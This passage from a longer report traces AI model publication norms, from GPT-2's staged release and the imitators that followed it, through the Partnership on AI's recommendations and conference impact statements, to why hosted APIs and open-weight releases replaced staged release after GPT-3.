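| Developer and model | What it did | Stated reason | Influence of OpenAI | How any withholding ended |
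|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute, Grover-Mega (1.5 billion) | Gave weights only to approved researchers | Help defenders without releasing an attack too early | Partly inspired by GPT-2 | Full release, 17 September 2019 |
| Hugging Face, chatbot based on GPT-2 | Withheld the large model | Ethical concerns | Probable | No second stage announced |
| AI21 Labs, HAIM (345 million) | Offered nothing above this size | Matched what others had published | Possible | Offered a different, much larger model in 2021 |
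| Leahy, copy of GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Cancelled a planned release | Support a norm of caution | Direct | Largely pointless after OpenGPT-2 in August 2019 |
| Gokaslan and Cohen, OpenGPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Published everything | Replication was easy; defenders needed models | Released in opposition to OpenAI's strategy | Nothing withheld |
| Salesforce, CTRL | Published with an ethical analysis | Tried out a review process | Possible, through the Partnership on AI | Nothing withheld |
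| NVIDIA, version of GPT-2 (8.3 billion) | Had not published the weights by August | No safety reason reported | No sign of any | Not a staged release |

Grover and Leahy are clear cases of imitation, and Hugging Face is a probable one. All three decisions date from May and June 2019, shortly after OpenAI released its second GPT-2 model. Only the Grover team did something close to a full staged release, with smaller models first, research in between and the largest model last. It finished in less than half the time OpenAI took.

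OpenAI was therefore right that coordination was possible, but the examples were modest. Two academic or student projects and one start-up held back for a while, and none of them gave up a major product. In August, OpenAI wrote that other developers had "explicitly adopted" staged release. In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote more carefully that these developers had shown "a similarly cautious mindset". The same passage included the Brown students, even though they had published their model to show that OpenAI's delay did not work.

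The claim was also out of date almost immediately, because the Brown students released their full-size copy later that month and the Grover team released Grover-Mega in September. OpenAI had persuaded most of the people it is known to have spoken with to at least consider the risks, but one group that disagreed could still make a full-size copy public.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each take some action alone, the one who is most optimistic about it decides for everybody. Suppose that n groups have a copy of a model and each has a probability q of publishing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

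1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If six groups each independently had a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish is about 74%. Persuading one group never to publish, as OpenAI and Shlegeris persuaded Leahy, would lower that only to about 67%. To get it below 10%, OpenAI would have had to reduce each group's chance to less than 2%, including groups it might not have known about.

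## Attempts to write shared publication rules

OpenAI could try to persuade developers one at a time, as it did with Connor Leahy, but it could not talk to groups it had never heard of. A rule that most AI researchers accepted might influence those groups too. OpenAI began looking for one in March 2019 with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and campaign groups. In June the two started a project on publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what researchers publish, when and to whom. The main result was the Partnership on AI's paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Its six recommendations were mostly about getting researchers to consider the risks of their work, and none was to withhold a model.

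### The dinner in March 2019

A few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, it and the Partnership hosted a dinner at which AI researchers practised deciding what to publish. As Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (2019), the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group considered an invented breakthrough, such as a program that generates realistic video or one that finds security flaws in software, and had to decide whether to publish the company's paper, code, training data and finished model.

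One conclusion was that refusing to publish might delay a technology by only a few months or years, so the delay mattered only for how defenders could use it. Several guests doubted that a company could keep a large project secret, since leaks sometimes force a company to publish before it is ready. Many said it was easier to prevent harm while designing a project than after finishing it. A company might do better not to build a dangerous system than to build one and withhold it. OpenAI had already built GPT-2, so this advice could only help with later models.

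Twenty researchers answered a short survey after the dinner. Some thought openness was best in almost every case, some thought a review before publication might be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field was going to become less open, everyone should follow the same standards. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific, but the answers show how hard it was for the Partnership to write common rules when researchers wanted them but disagreed about what they should be.

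### Options between publishing and withholding

In July 2019, Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge tried to make the disagreement less stark. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, argued that a developer has many more choices than to publish or not. It can decide separately what to release, to whom and when. They listed several ways to delay a release:

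- **Timed release:** the developer announces a publication date in advance, so that others can prepare.
- **Periodic evaluation:** the developer sets dates on which it will reconsider, for example every two months, but does not promise to publish.
- **Evented release:** the developer waits for something to happen elsewhere, such as another group replicating the work.
- **Staged release:** the developer publishes increasingly powerful versions, either on a fixed timetable or in response to outside events.

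In these terms, OpenAI began with a single periodic evaluation in February and moved to staged release in May. Hugh Zhang had asked for a timed release, which lets defenders know how long they have and stops the developer from extending the delay indefinitely. But it also commits the developer to publishing even if the developer discovers a serious danger before the deadline. An evented release can leave the decision to the least cautious developer, as partly happened with the Grover team's full release.

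Ovadya and Whittlestone also distinguished three ways in which research can help an attacker. A "product hazard" is software that people with little skill can use at once. A "data hazard" is material, such as model weights or training code, that helps people with some technical ability. An "attention hazard" is information that draws attention to a harmful idea. Reducing one hazard can increase another. Public warnings may attract attackers, as OpenAI's did with GPT-2, but without public concern, technology companies may not build defences.

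Ovadya and Whittlestone did not think a lack of misuse proved a technology harmless. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Its developers had kept their code private, so some researchers were withholding risky work well before GPT-2. But once somebody makes a convenient tool, access to the technology is very hard to reverse. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet".

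They named four obstacles to controlling harm by limiting access to research:

- Two pieces of research that seem harmless may be dangerous in combination.
- A field may advance in such small steps that nobody can say which one is dangerous.
- The capability that researchers are trying to build may itself be open to abuse. A program that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them.
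- Some developers may ignore an agreement that others keep, and gain a competitive advantage.

Ovadya and Whittlestone had no solution to these problems, but thought that slowing the spread of a technology could still reduce harm. They wanted regular workshops, funding for experts to assess research proposals, and a common system for vetting people who asked for restricted models, so that developers such as Rowan Zellers would not have to do it themselves. Ovadya and Whittlestone also appealed to people who valued openness, arguing that developers were already withholding results on their own judgement and that better procedures might lead them to publish more.

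### Who should decide, and how to detect excuses

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, published *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. She found that few of the many new ethical guidelines for AI acknowledged that limited release might sometimes be right. She named three that did. OpenAI had written one and helped write another, and a group of experts advising the European Union had written the third.

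Crootof thought OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias. She wanted developers to consider accidents too, along with how long any harm would last, whether the people harmed would find out and could get redress, and what society loses when developers don't publish. She left open whether the researchers, their employer, an independent board or a government should make this assessment, and suggested that different kinds of harm might need different assessors.

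She also considered what she called the pretext problem, in which a company exaggerates a danger to justify keeping a commercial secret. In her view, a developer that withholds a model can still explain what the model can do and why it isn't being published. Other researchers can then criticise weak excuses, and each dispute makes the norm clearer. This works only if outsiders can judge the developer's claims. Zhang's trouble with GPT-2's samples suggests that outsiders often can't without some access to the model.

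Most of these proposals relied on developers' goodwill, but Crootof thought governments could create incentives. They could make developers liable for harm, offer tax breaks, or require a thorough risk assessment from anyone who wanted a government contract. Philanthropic funders could attach the same condition to research grants.

OpenAI made its own recommendations in a November 2019 report by Solaiman and colleagues. It wanted AI researchers to develop principles for weighing benefits against harms before publication, which it had found difficult with GPT-2. It also wanted laboratories to tell each other more about unpublished work, since one developer's decision often depends on what others are about to release. Its third recommendation was to find a simpler way to share models with outside researchers than negotiating a contract with each group. One possibility was to vet people once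 and give them access to several models on the same terms, much as some geneticists share data. This would save work, but OpenAI warned that every additional partner makes a leak more likely.

### Lessons from computer security and biology

OpenAI had borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure from computer security. The Partnership explained on a web page about its project, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, why AI developers could not simply copy the practice. A software maker that learns of a flaw can repair its own program, but realistic fake video exploits a feature of human vision that nobody can repair, so it is unclear whom to warn. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had made much the same objection about GPT-2.

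A developer could warn researchers who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be such a researcher. Checking those claims takes time and invites accusations of gatekeeping. The developer would also have to find the right people without revealing the technology it wanted to keep secret. Leibowicz and colleagues still found the comparison useful for planning a delay, because it makes a developer ask how much notice defenders need and whether a few large organisations could put the defences in place.

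Biologists sort laboratory work into safety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. The Partnership on AI suggested that AI researchers could also sort their work by risk and publish it differently at each level. To do so, they would have to agree on what counts as risky, and the Partnership acknowledged in 2021 that researchers did not agree on this.

Biologists still disagree among themselves about publication. An American advisory board once recommended removing parts of a study, then reversed its decision after seeing a revised manuscript. In 2018 a journal published a paper on how to synthesise horsepox, although microbiologists feared it could help someone bring back smallpox. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommended borrowing from biology and computer security, but warned that having rules does not mean that people follow them or that the rules do any good.

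The Partnership also described how developers could undermine each other if they acted separately. A company might delay a system to work on safeguards while a competitor launched a similar system without any. A conference might reject a paper because its authors had withheld dangerous training data. Researchers who delayed publication might lose the credit for a discovery.

The Partnership suggested that researchers who delay publishing a paper could protect their credit by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the paper's text. Nobody can work out the text from the string. When the researcher eventually publishes the paper, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. This protects a claim to have been first, but it does not replace the citations and job offers that a published paper brings.

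### The six recommendations

The Partnership issued its recommendations to three groups in May 2021. By then, OpenAI's project had become a broader effort to change how AI researchers think about the consequences of their work.

| Group | What the Partnership recommended |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report what is new in the work, the reasons for doing it, its possible consequences and the computing it used |
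| | 2. Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | 3. Review possible consequences early, while a project can still change |
| | 4. Commend researchers who identify possible harms |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have reviewers assess how seriously authors have considered consequences |
| | 6. Set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be dangerous |

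Only the sixth recommendation deals directly with withholding research. If the separate panel considered an otherwise good paper dangerous, it could look for a safer way to publish it, such as removing some details, sharing code only with vetted people, or using a staged release. In some cases a conference might refuse to publish the paper. GPT-2's staged release had helped to start the discussion, but the Partnership wanted to keep such measures for rare cases and thought that researchers should publish most work as widely as possible.

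The Partnership had a good reason for separating the fifth and sixth recommendations. If reviewers could reject a paper because it listed serious risks, authors would learn to hide them. Ordinary reviewers should therefore judge only how thoroughly a paper discusses its risks, and leave the other panel to decide whether the work is dangerous. That panel should not rely on the authors' list either.

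The Partnership also wanted the length of a paper's discussion of risks to match the importance of the work. Researchers reporting a small improvement could cite someone else's account of the risks, while those reporting a breakthrough should write their own. The Partnership recognised that some might play down their results to avoid the extra work. Reporting the amount of computing power used would help others estimate what it would cost an attacker to build a similar model.

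These recommendations would have done little to constrain the release of GPT-2. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper on its own website, so no conference reviewer could have asked for changes. The Partnership encouraged researchers who bypassed peer review to follow its recommendations voluntarily, but its members had not agreed to be bound by them. People from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft gave feedback on the recommendations, but the Partnership stated that its paper did not represent the views of any member.

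It also focused on research papers and left products to later work, though it acknowledged that AI companies often draw no clear line between the two. This was a serious gap because a company can follow every recommendation when it writes a paper and still release the model however it likes.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced its own rule in 2020, a year before the Partnership's paper. It required authors to describe the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, good and bad. Its communications chair told VentureBeat that it planned to publish these statements with the papers (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*). NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full papers that year, so the rule reached far more researchers than OpenAI could have contacted itself.

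Many authors were unsure what to write. According to the Partnership, some described only benefits, because the US National Science Foundation uses the phrase "broader impacts" in roughly that sense when it awards grants. Others thought NeurIPS wanted only a list of harms.

The requirement lasted one year. NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist in 2021, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021). Authors no longer had to write a statement, although the conference encouraged them to discuss harmful effects. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* adds that NeurIPS could now reject papers on ethical grounds.

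By 2023 the checklist asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". They could answer yes, no or not applicable, with an explanation where appropriate. An author could evidently complete the form without discussing any harm. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, quotes the question and notes that ICML, another leading conference, had more recently begun to require impact statements. Conferences were therefore still asking about consequences five years after GPT-2. But researchers can still put a rejected paper online, along with the model.

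### Stanford's proposal for a review board

In May 2022, four Stanford researchers proposed that developers stop deciding entirely on their own how to give access to foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes very different policies on access to the models themselves. Some developers published their models, others offered access through an interface, and Google and DeepMind had released only papers on their largest ones.

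The proposed board would review requests for access case by case. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share and what research it most wanted. A researcher would send a proposal of two or three pages, stating what kind of access the project needed and how it would manage the risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review the proposal and could negotiate changes. The board would then make a recommendation, and the developer would make the final decision.

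Liang and colleagues hoped that these individual decisions would gradually form a common standard, as court rulings build up case law. Board members could agree on a particular request without agreeing on a general principle, which avoided the problem of the 2019 dinner. Access would also widen in stages, from trusted colleagues to approved applicants and then the public. Before public release, there should be enough time for analysis and the model should meet a safety standard, which OpenAI had not set for GPT-2.

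The board could not force a developer to do anything, but others could see if a developer rejected its advice, and Liang and colleagues expected the discussion itself to change some decisions. The board would also have little influence over a developer who wanted to publish everything, since researchers don't need permission to use a public model. In 2019 such a board could have given more academics access to GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding it, but it could not have stopped the Brown students from publishing their copy.

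### Whether the rules changed any release

Solaiman and colleagues named two early trials of the Partnership's work. One was Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL. In the other, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon consulted a steering committee at the Partnership when designing a competition to detect faked videos. The committee may have improved the competition, but neither trial led a company to hold back a model it would otherwise have published.

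Liang and colleagues would have had good reason to cite such a case in 2022 if they had known of one. They wrote that the field "currently lacks norms on release", a year after the Partnership had issued its recommendations. The recommendations may have had less visible effects. If a researcher drops a dangerous project after an early discussion, there is no model to withhold, and the Partnership particularly wanted these discussions to happen early.

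Later proposals gave companies more of the work. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a company's board could decide when to use staged release, which it defines as publishing larger models only if no meaningful misuse of the smaller ones appears. This is stricter than OpenAI's 2019 policy, but it depends on whether the company can detect misuse. The Partnership had also moved beyond research papers by September 2023. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) cites its announcement that it was developing shared protocols for the safety of large models. By then, open release had become the most common approach for publicly disclosed models, according to Stanford HAI's *Considerations Governing Open Foundation Models*.

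## Why the practice faded from GPT-3 onwards

OpenAI did not use staged release for its next language model, GPT-3. From June 2020 it let approved customers query the model on its servers but did not release the weights. Over the next three years other developers published models as large as GPT-3, mostly without pausing to look for misuse. People have given five main explanations for the change: hosted access served the same purpose better, replication made withholding pointless, commercial secrecy replaced caution, the lack of visible harm discredited the practice, and nobody could enforce it.

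### GPT-3 as a hosted service

GPT-3 was a scaled-up GPT-2. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on about 50 times as much text. Shevlane cites an estimate that training took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about 124 times the 2.5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2. Users could often get GPT-3 to do a new task by typing a description and a few examples, whereas GPT-2 would have needed fine-tuning.

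OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 with almost no publicity. An employee, to whom Shevlane gives the pseudonym Cameron, said OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months because of its concerns about AGI. It then released "a really big, dull paper" full of graphs, with no blog post and few prominent samples. OpenAI was still being cautious, but other developers couldn't follow its example because it no longer announced what it was doing.

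Cameron also described the strain of waiting to publish when another laboratory might do so first. The effort to avoid attention failed once OpenAI had a product to sell. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in late July, nearly two months after the paper came out, when early customers posted examples of the model writing working software.

The product was an API for GPT-3. It began in early 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI's researchers had noticed they learned more about their models when more colleagues tried them. They soon realised they could sell it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron said this gave OpenAI "a slight incentive" to make money.

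OpenAI opened the API to selected applicants on 11 June 2020. The press noticed the contrast with GPT-2 at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) began by observing that OpenAI had withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models:

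- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The largest models were so expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could afford the API.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse. It thought it "inherently safer" to start with narrow access and widen it than to publish a model it could not take back.

The third reason is the argument for GPT-2's staged release, applied to a different technology. Another OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, described the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

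### How OpenAI widened access

Developers had to pass an OpenAI review before launching a product built on GPT-3. OpenAI asked what the product was for, who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. It was most wary of open-ended products, which let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. A developer could make a product safer by having a person check the output, limiting its length or subject, or filtering it. OpenAI would cut off customers whose products caused harm, including harassment, spam and astroturfing, which were among the abuses people had feared from GPT-2.

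OpenAI also ran a programme for academics. By September 2020 it had admitted very few of its tens of thousands of applicants. The first results came from the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's GPT-2 partners, and from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, whose researchers had built Grover.

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft announced in a headline that it would "exclusively license" the model, but OpenAI (2020) assured API customers that nothing would change for them. The exclusivity can't have covered ordinary use of the API, so Microsoft presumably got deeper access than any other company. OpenAI's approved partners in 2019 had been academics studying the risks of GPT-2, but a year later its most privileged partner was an investor that wanted to sell products.

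OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021, letting developers in supported countries sign up and start at once. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and versions of the model that followed instructions better. It still reviewed developers' products before launch and monitored them afterwards, and it banned uses including political campaigning, spam and disinformation.

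GPT-3 therefore took 17 months to go from a private trial to open registration, almost twice as long as GPT-2 took from announcement to full publication. OpenAI also released its image generator DALL·E 2 in stages, but more quickly. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then added 1,000 people a week, then began charging. By September 2022 anyone could join, and 1.5 million users were making more than two million images a day.

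People kept using the term "staged release" for hosted models, although its meaning had changed. *Staged release*, a post on LessWrong, points out that for GPT-2 the term specifically meant publishing the weights of a weaker model before those of a stronger one. For hosted models, it can mean starting with a weaker version, with fewer users or with some functions turned off.

### EleutherAI's open copies

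In July 2020, Connor Leahy, who had cancelled the release of his GPT-2 copy the year before, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao to build a publicly available equivalent of GPT-3. It began as an online chat group for volunteers. Its director, Stella Biderman, later wrote in a statement to the US Senate that the founders started it because they expected models like GPT-3 to shape the future of AI. They also thought that OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was stifling research into what such models could do, where they failed and how they were biased.

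EleutherAI published models with 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters in 2021, then the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open language model in the world. The order resembles GPT-2's staged release, but EleutherAI published the largest model it could train each time and wasn't holding back a better one.

EleutherAI gave its reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. Some safety research, especially interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), is possible only with the weights. Some abilities also appear only in large models, so researchers can't study them in small ones. Since GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study. It wanted the research to start before truly dangerous models arrived. It would not have published a model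 of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

EleutherAI also argued that the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99% of the damage by showing that a developer could get a far more capable model just by building a larger one, which any rich organisation could now do. EleutherAI guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause over 99% of the harm, and that withholding a model wouldn't stop them. It dismissed commercial APIs as close to "security theatre", since they cost large companies little while cheap troll farms carried on as before.

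Parts of EleutherAI's argument are weaker than they sound. It gave no data for its 99% figures, and its list of organisations that were "acquiring such capabilities" includes Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA had trained in 2019, before GPT-3 existed. It also claimed that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, just about anyone could, but the volunteers had not built one. Almost two years after the GPT-3 paper, their best model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Leahy had worked alone on GPT-2, but he told Shevlane that he could never have done this work alone because a model this large has to be split across many machines.

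The argument about research is stronger. OpenAI's API showed users the five most likely next tokens and their probabilities, and later let them fine-tune the model remotely, but it did not let them examine the model's internals.

Leahy only partly changed his position. In 2019 he had accepted that researchers should practise restraint on harmless models to prepare for dangerous ones. EleutherAI judged each model by its own risks and benefits, which gave it no reason to withhold a harmless model for practice. But Leahy still worried about AI. He told Shevlane that most researchers had considered scaling "a very silly thing to do" until GPT-3, and that by proving them wrong OpenAI had possibly done one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. On this view, OpenAI should have withheld the result, which it published, rather than the model. Leahy later led a company, Conjecture, that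 keeps its models private by default. He denied that this contradicted his earlier work, on the grounds that EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything.

### From OPT to gpt-oss

Larger organisations soon went further than EleutherAI. In 2022 Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3's size and gave the weights to researchers who applied, much as the Grover team had done. The same year BigScience, a large group of volunteer researchers, published BLOOM for anyone to download. Its licence prohibited a list of harmful uses and required anyone who passed the model on to keep the same restrictions, but the developers had no way of seeing what people did with private copies.

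Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022 before Stability AI's planned release, and Meta's language model LLaMA also leaked in 2023. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 087*, the open-source developer Shivanshu Purohit recalled that people with an academic email address could get LLaMA's weights, until someone posted them publicly on a file-sharing network. Meta itself made the next version, Llama 2, openly available.

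| Model | Year | First access to the weights | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | None; hosted only | Open registration for the hosted service in 2021 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | Public download | Nothing left to withhold |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | Researchers who applied | Public equivalent (BLOOM) the same year |
| BLOOM | 2022 | Public download, with prohibited uses | Nothing left to withhold |
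| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | Hosted, with publication planned | Leak after 12 days |
| LLaMA | 2023 | Approved researchers | Leak, then open release of Llama 2 |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | Public download | Nothing left to withhold |

Vetted access had worked for GPT-2, at least in that no partner is known to have leaked it. Part of the difference may be the number of people involved. One careless recipient is enough for a leak, so the formula for the unilateralist's curse applies here too. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model. The chance of a leak is then 0.4% with OpenAI's four partners, about 3% with the 30 teams that received Grover, and 63% with 1,000 recipients. For any small risk per person, a leak is much more likely if a developer shares its model with many academics than if it shares it with a few.

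OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, which press reports described as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Competition had changed the company's position. In January, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about sharing its technology. Fortune (2025) reported his remarks in April, when OpenAI was planning the release.

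### Hosted access as a better tool

If hosting replaced staged release because it controlled misuse better, developers worried about misuse should have chosen it, and it should have caught abuses that staged release could not. OpenAI chose hosting, as did the start-ups Cohere and AI21 Labs, which trained models similar to GPT-3 and adopted usage rules very like OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21 had linked its own name to OpenAI's charter several times in its terms of use, apparently by mistake. More companies are known to have copied this arrangement than copied the staged release of GPT-2.

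Robin thought OpenAI broke less with precedent in 2020 than in 2019, because companies already sold software through APIs, whereas staged release had required researchers to give up a custom they valued. Hosting also suited the new models because few people could have run GPT-3 themselves. Leahy estimated that the necessary hardware cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even EleutherAI's 2.7-billion-parameter model drew constant complaints from people who couldn't use it. Users also had less need for their own copy to fine-tune, because they could steer GPT-3 with written instructions.

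In April 2021, OpenAI found through its monitoring that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter. Some players complained that the filter violated their privacy and blocked innocent phrases, such as a reference to an "8-year-old laptop". OpenAI could not have monitored downloaded copies of GPT-2 in this way or made developers filter them.

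OpenAI could not detect some other kinds of abuse. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human blogger. He had no access to the API, so he asked a doctoral student to run his prompts. He wrote a title, a summary and the opening sentences, picked the best of five to ten continuations, and published about one post a day for two weeks. One reached the top of the popular forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped when he chose to. The posts were ordinary self-help advice, and OpenAI couldn't see from its servers that he was publishing them as a human blogger's work. People had feared very similar misuse of GPT-2.

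Hosting gave OpenAI more control than staged release, though not complete control. It explains the behaviour of companies that wanted to keep their models, but not that of EleutherAI, BigScience or Meta, which could have hosted their models but released the weights instead. The staged release of GPT-2 also ended with the model available to everybody, whereas OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights when it ended the waiting list.

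### Replication

Many people in 2019 thought withholding GPT-2 was pointless because others could copy it, and OpenGPT-2 seemed to confirm this within six months. If developers gave up staged release for this reason, we would expect them to have kept withholding models that were harder to copy and published those that others had already matched.

GPT-3 fits the first half of this prediction. Its size protected it from being copied quickly, which Shevlane calls a "compute moat". He writes that open copies had ended OpenAI's control of GPT-2 within four to seven months, but that in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the public still had no equivalent. OpenAI's own staff had expected a shorter delay. Cameron called the moat "tiny" and expected it to last a year at most, and EleutherAI cited an OpenAI estimate of about six months. DeepMind, Huawei and the South Korean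 developers of HyperCLOVA had all trained comparable models by the end of 2021, but they kept them private, so the public had to wait for OPT and BLOOM.

Cheap replication therefore helps to explain why OpenAI stopped withholding GPT-2. It can't explain why OpenAI didn't stage the release of GPT-3, because withholding was much more effective in 2020 than in 2019. OpenAI had more time before others could replicate the model, but chose not to use it for a staged release.

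The second half of the prediction did not hold for GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights after other developers released larger models, but it did not publish GPT-3's weights when OPT and BLOOM matched that model's size in 2022.

Replication had more influence on the developers who published. Leahy told VentureBeat that models like GPT-3 would become a commodity whether or not EleutherAI released one, and that releasing one would mainly give academics something to study. The Grover team had used the same reasoning in September 2019. That reasoning was easier to justify for Grover, which joined several public models of its size, than for GPT-NeoX-20B, which was larger than any other open model when it came out.

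### Commercial secrecy

The first reason OpenAI gave for not publishing GPT-3 was revenue. If money was the real reason, one would expect companies to restrict the models they can sell, keep restricting them after the danger has passed, and publish models when publishing benefits them more.

The cases fit a commercial explanation well. OpenAI released GPT-2, which earned it nothing, but withheld GPT-3's weights while selling access to the model. It also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, so it was willing to share more with a large company than with the public. The best test is what a developer does once the public has an equivalent model. A developer that withholds only out of caution then has much less reason to continue, but one that sells access could still lose customers by releasing its model. OpenAI continued to withhold GPT-3 after OPT and BLOOM came out, as a seller would.

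OpenAI's return to open weights also fits this explanation. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, told Fortune that value was shifting from the models to the systems businesses build around them. An open model would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want ChatGPT or the API. By this account, OpenAI published some weights because it had less to lose by doing so, not because it had changed its mind about the danger.

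But OpenAI restricted GPT-3 more than it needed to protect a trade secret, which it could have done by keeping the weights private and selling access to anybody. It also made customers wait, reviewed their products and refused whole categories of business, including political campaigns. It may have done this partly to avoid bad publicity, which also costs money, so its motives remain unclear. Robin worried that open rivals would lead to misuse as well as lost sales, because customers "on the low end of the ethical scale" could use them to avoid OpenAI's rules.

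Shevlane thinks OpenAI may have chosen to host GPT-3 mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus, but he leaves the question open. In 2020 both aims called for keeping the weights on OpenAI's servers, so GPT-3 alone can't show which mattered more. Revenue does explain why the arrangement lasted, because hosting paid for itself, while staged release used up a developer's time and goodwill and brought in no money.

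Commercial secrecy explains only part of the change. EleutherAI and BigScience had no product to protect, and they moved towards openness partly in reaction to companies that had one.

### The absence of visible harm

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full, and no visible disaster followed. Developers might have concluded that the staged release had been unnecessary and that they could skip this step for later models.

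In a later comment to the NTIA, the American government agency for telecommunications policy, OpenAI wrote that it had gained the confidence to publish the largest GPT-2 model because it had not seen significant misuse of the smaller ones. EleutherAI reasoned similarly, treating GPT-3's uneventful first years as evidence that models of that size were safe to release.

OpenAI was stricter with GPT-3, though, publishing no size of the model after it had published every size of GPT-2. This suggests that the lack of visible harm from GPT-2's release had not discredited caution in general. OpenAI had good reason to treat the two models differently, since GPT-3 was much more capable and readers generally couldn't tell its fake news stories from real ones.

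EleutherAI didn't think language models were harmless either. It called them one more tool for attacking a society's shared sense of what is true, and argued for studying such attacks and building defences. It rejected withholding models because it thought doing so was useless. The AI Dungeon episode is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. The harm there was visible, and OpenAI responded with a filter and kept the service running. The outcome of GPT-2 made publishing easier to defend, but I can find no developer in these cases whose choice depended on it.

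### The lack of enforcement

No law or contract obliged developers to copy OpenAI in 2019, and the written rules that followed were not binding either. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI before releasing its model CTRL, but Shevlane learned that the Partnership's staff only supplied questions for Salesforce to ask itself. They did not recommend publication, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

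The practice was voluntary, so it broke down where someone had a reason to ignore it. Someone put LLaMA on a file-sharing network, overriding Meta's decision about who should have it. EleutherAI didn't need permission to copy GPT-3, but it did need computers, and for a while Google lent it some through the same programme that had supported the copies of GPT-2. In his newsletter in March 2021, Jack Clark criticised Google for promoting responsible AI while helping others to release models with real ethical problems, without having to say whether it approved. An EleutherAI member replied that the programme's manager knew exactly what the group was doing.

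Google was one of the few organisations that could have enforced a publication norm. Its programme could not supply enough computing power for a model of GPT-3's size, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up. They continued because CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered them its hardware in return for help in testing it. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed them for months. Hardware suppliers affected when the public got a large open model more than any publication norm did, though they were not trying to control its release.

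Weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because it was just as weak in 2019, when Leahy and Hugging Face voluntarily held models back. Cohere and AI21 also adopted OpenAI's usage rules voluntarily. But fewer developers now wanted to hold models back. Companies could restrict how their models were used while still selling access to them, and the volunteers had come to see withholding as part of the problem.

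Hosting and commercial interest best explain why some companies kept their weights private. The developers who published theirs mainly wanted to give researchers access, with easy replication as a supporting argument. None of the five explanations fully covers that motive, which OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 had strengthened.

### Whether developers abandoned caution or replaced it

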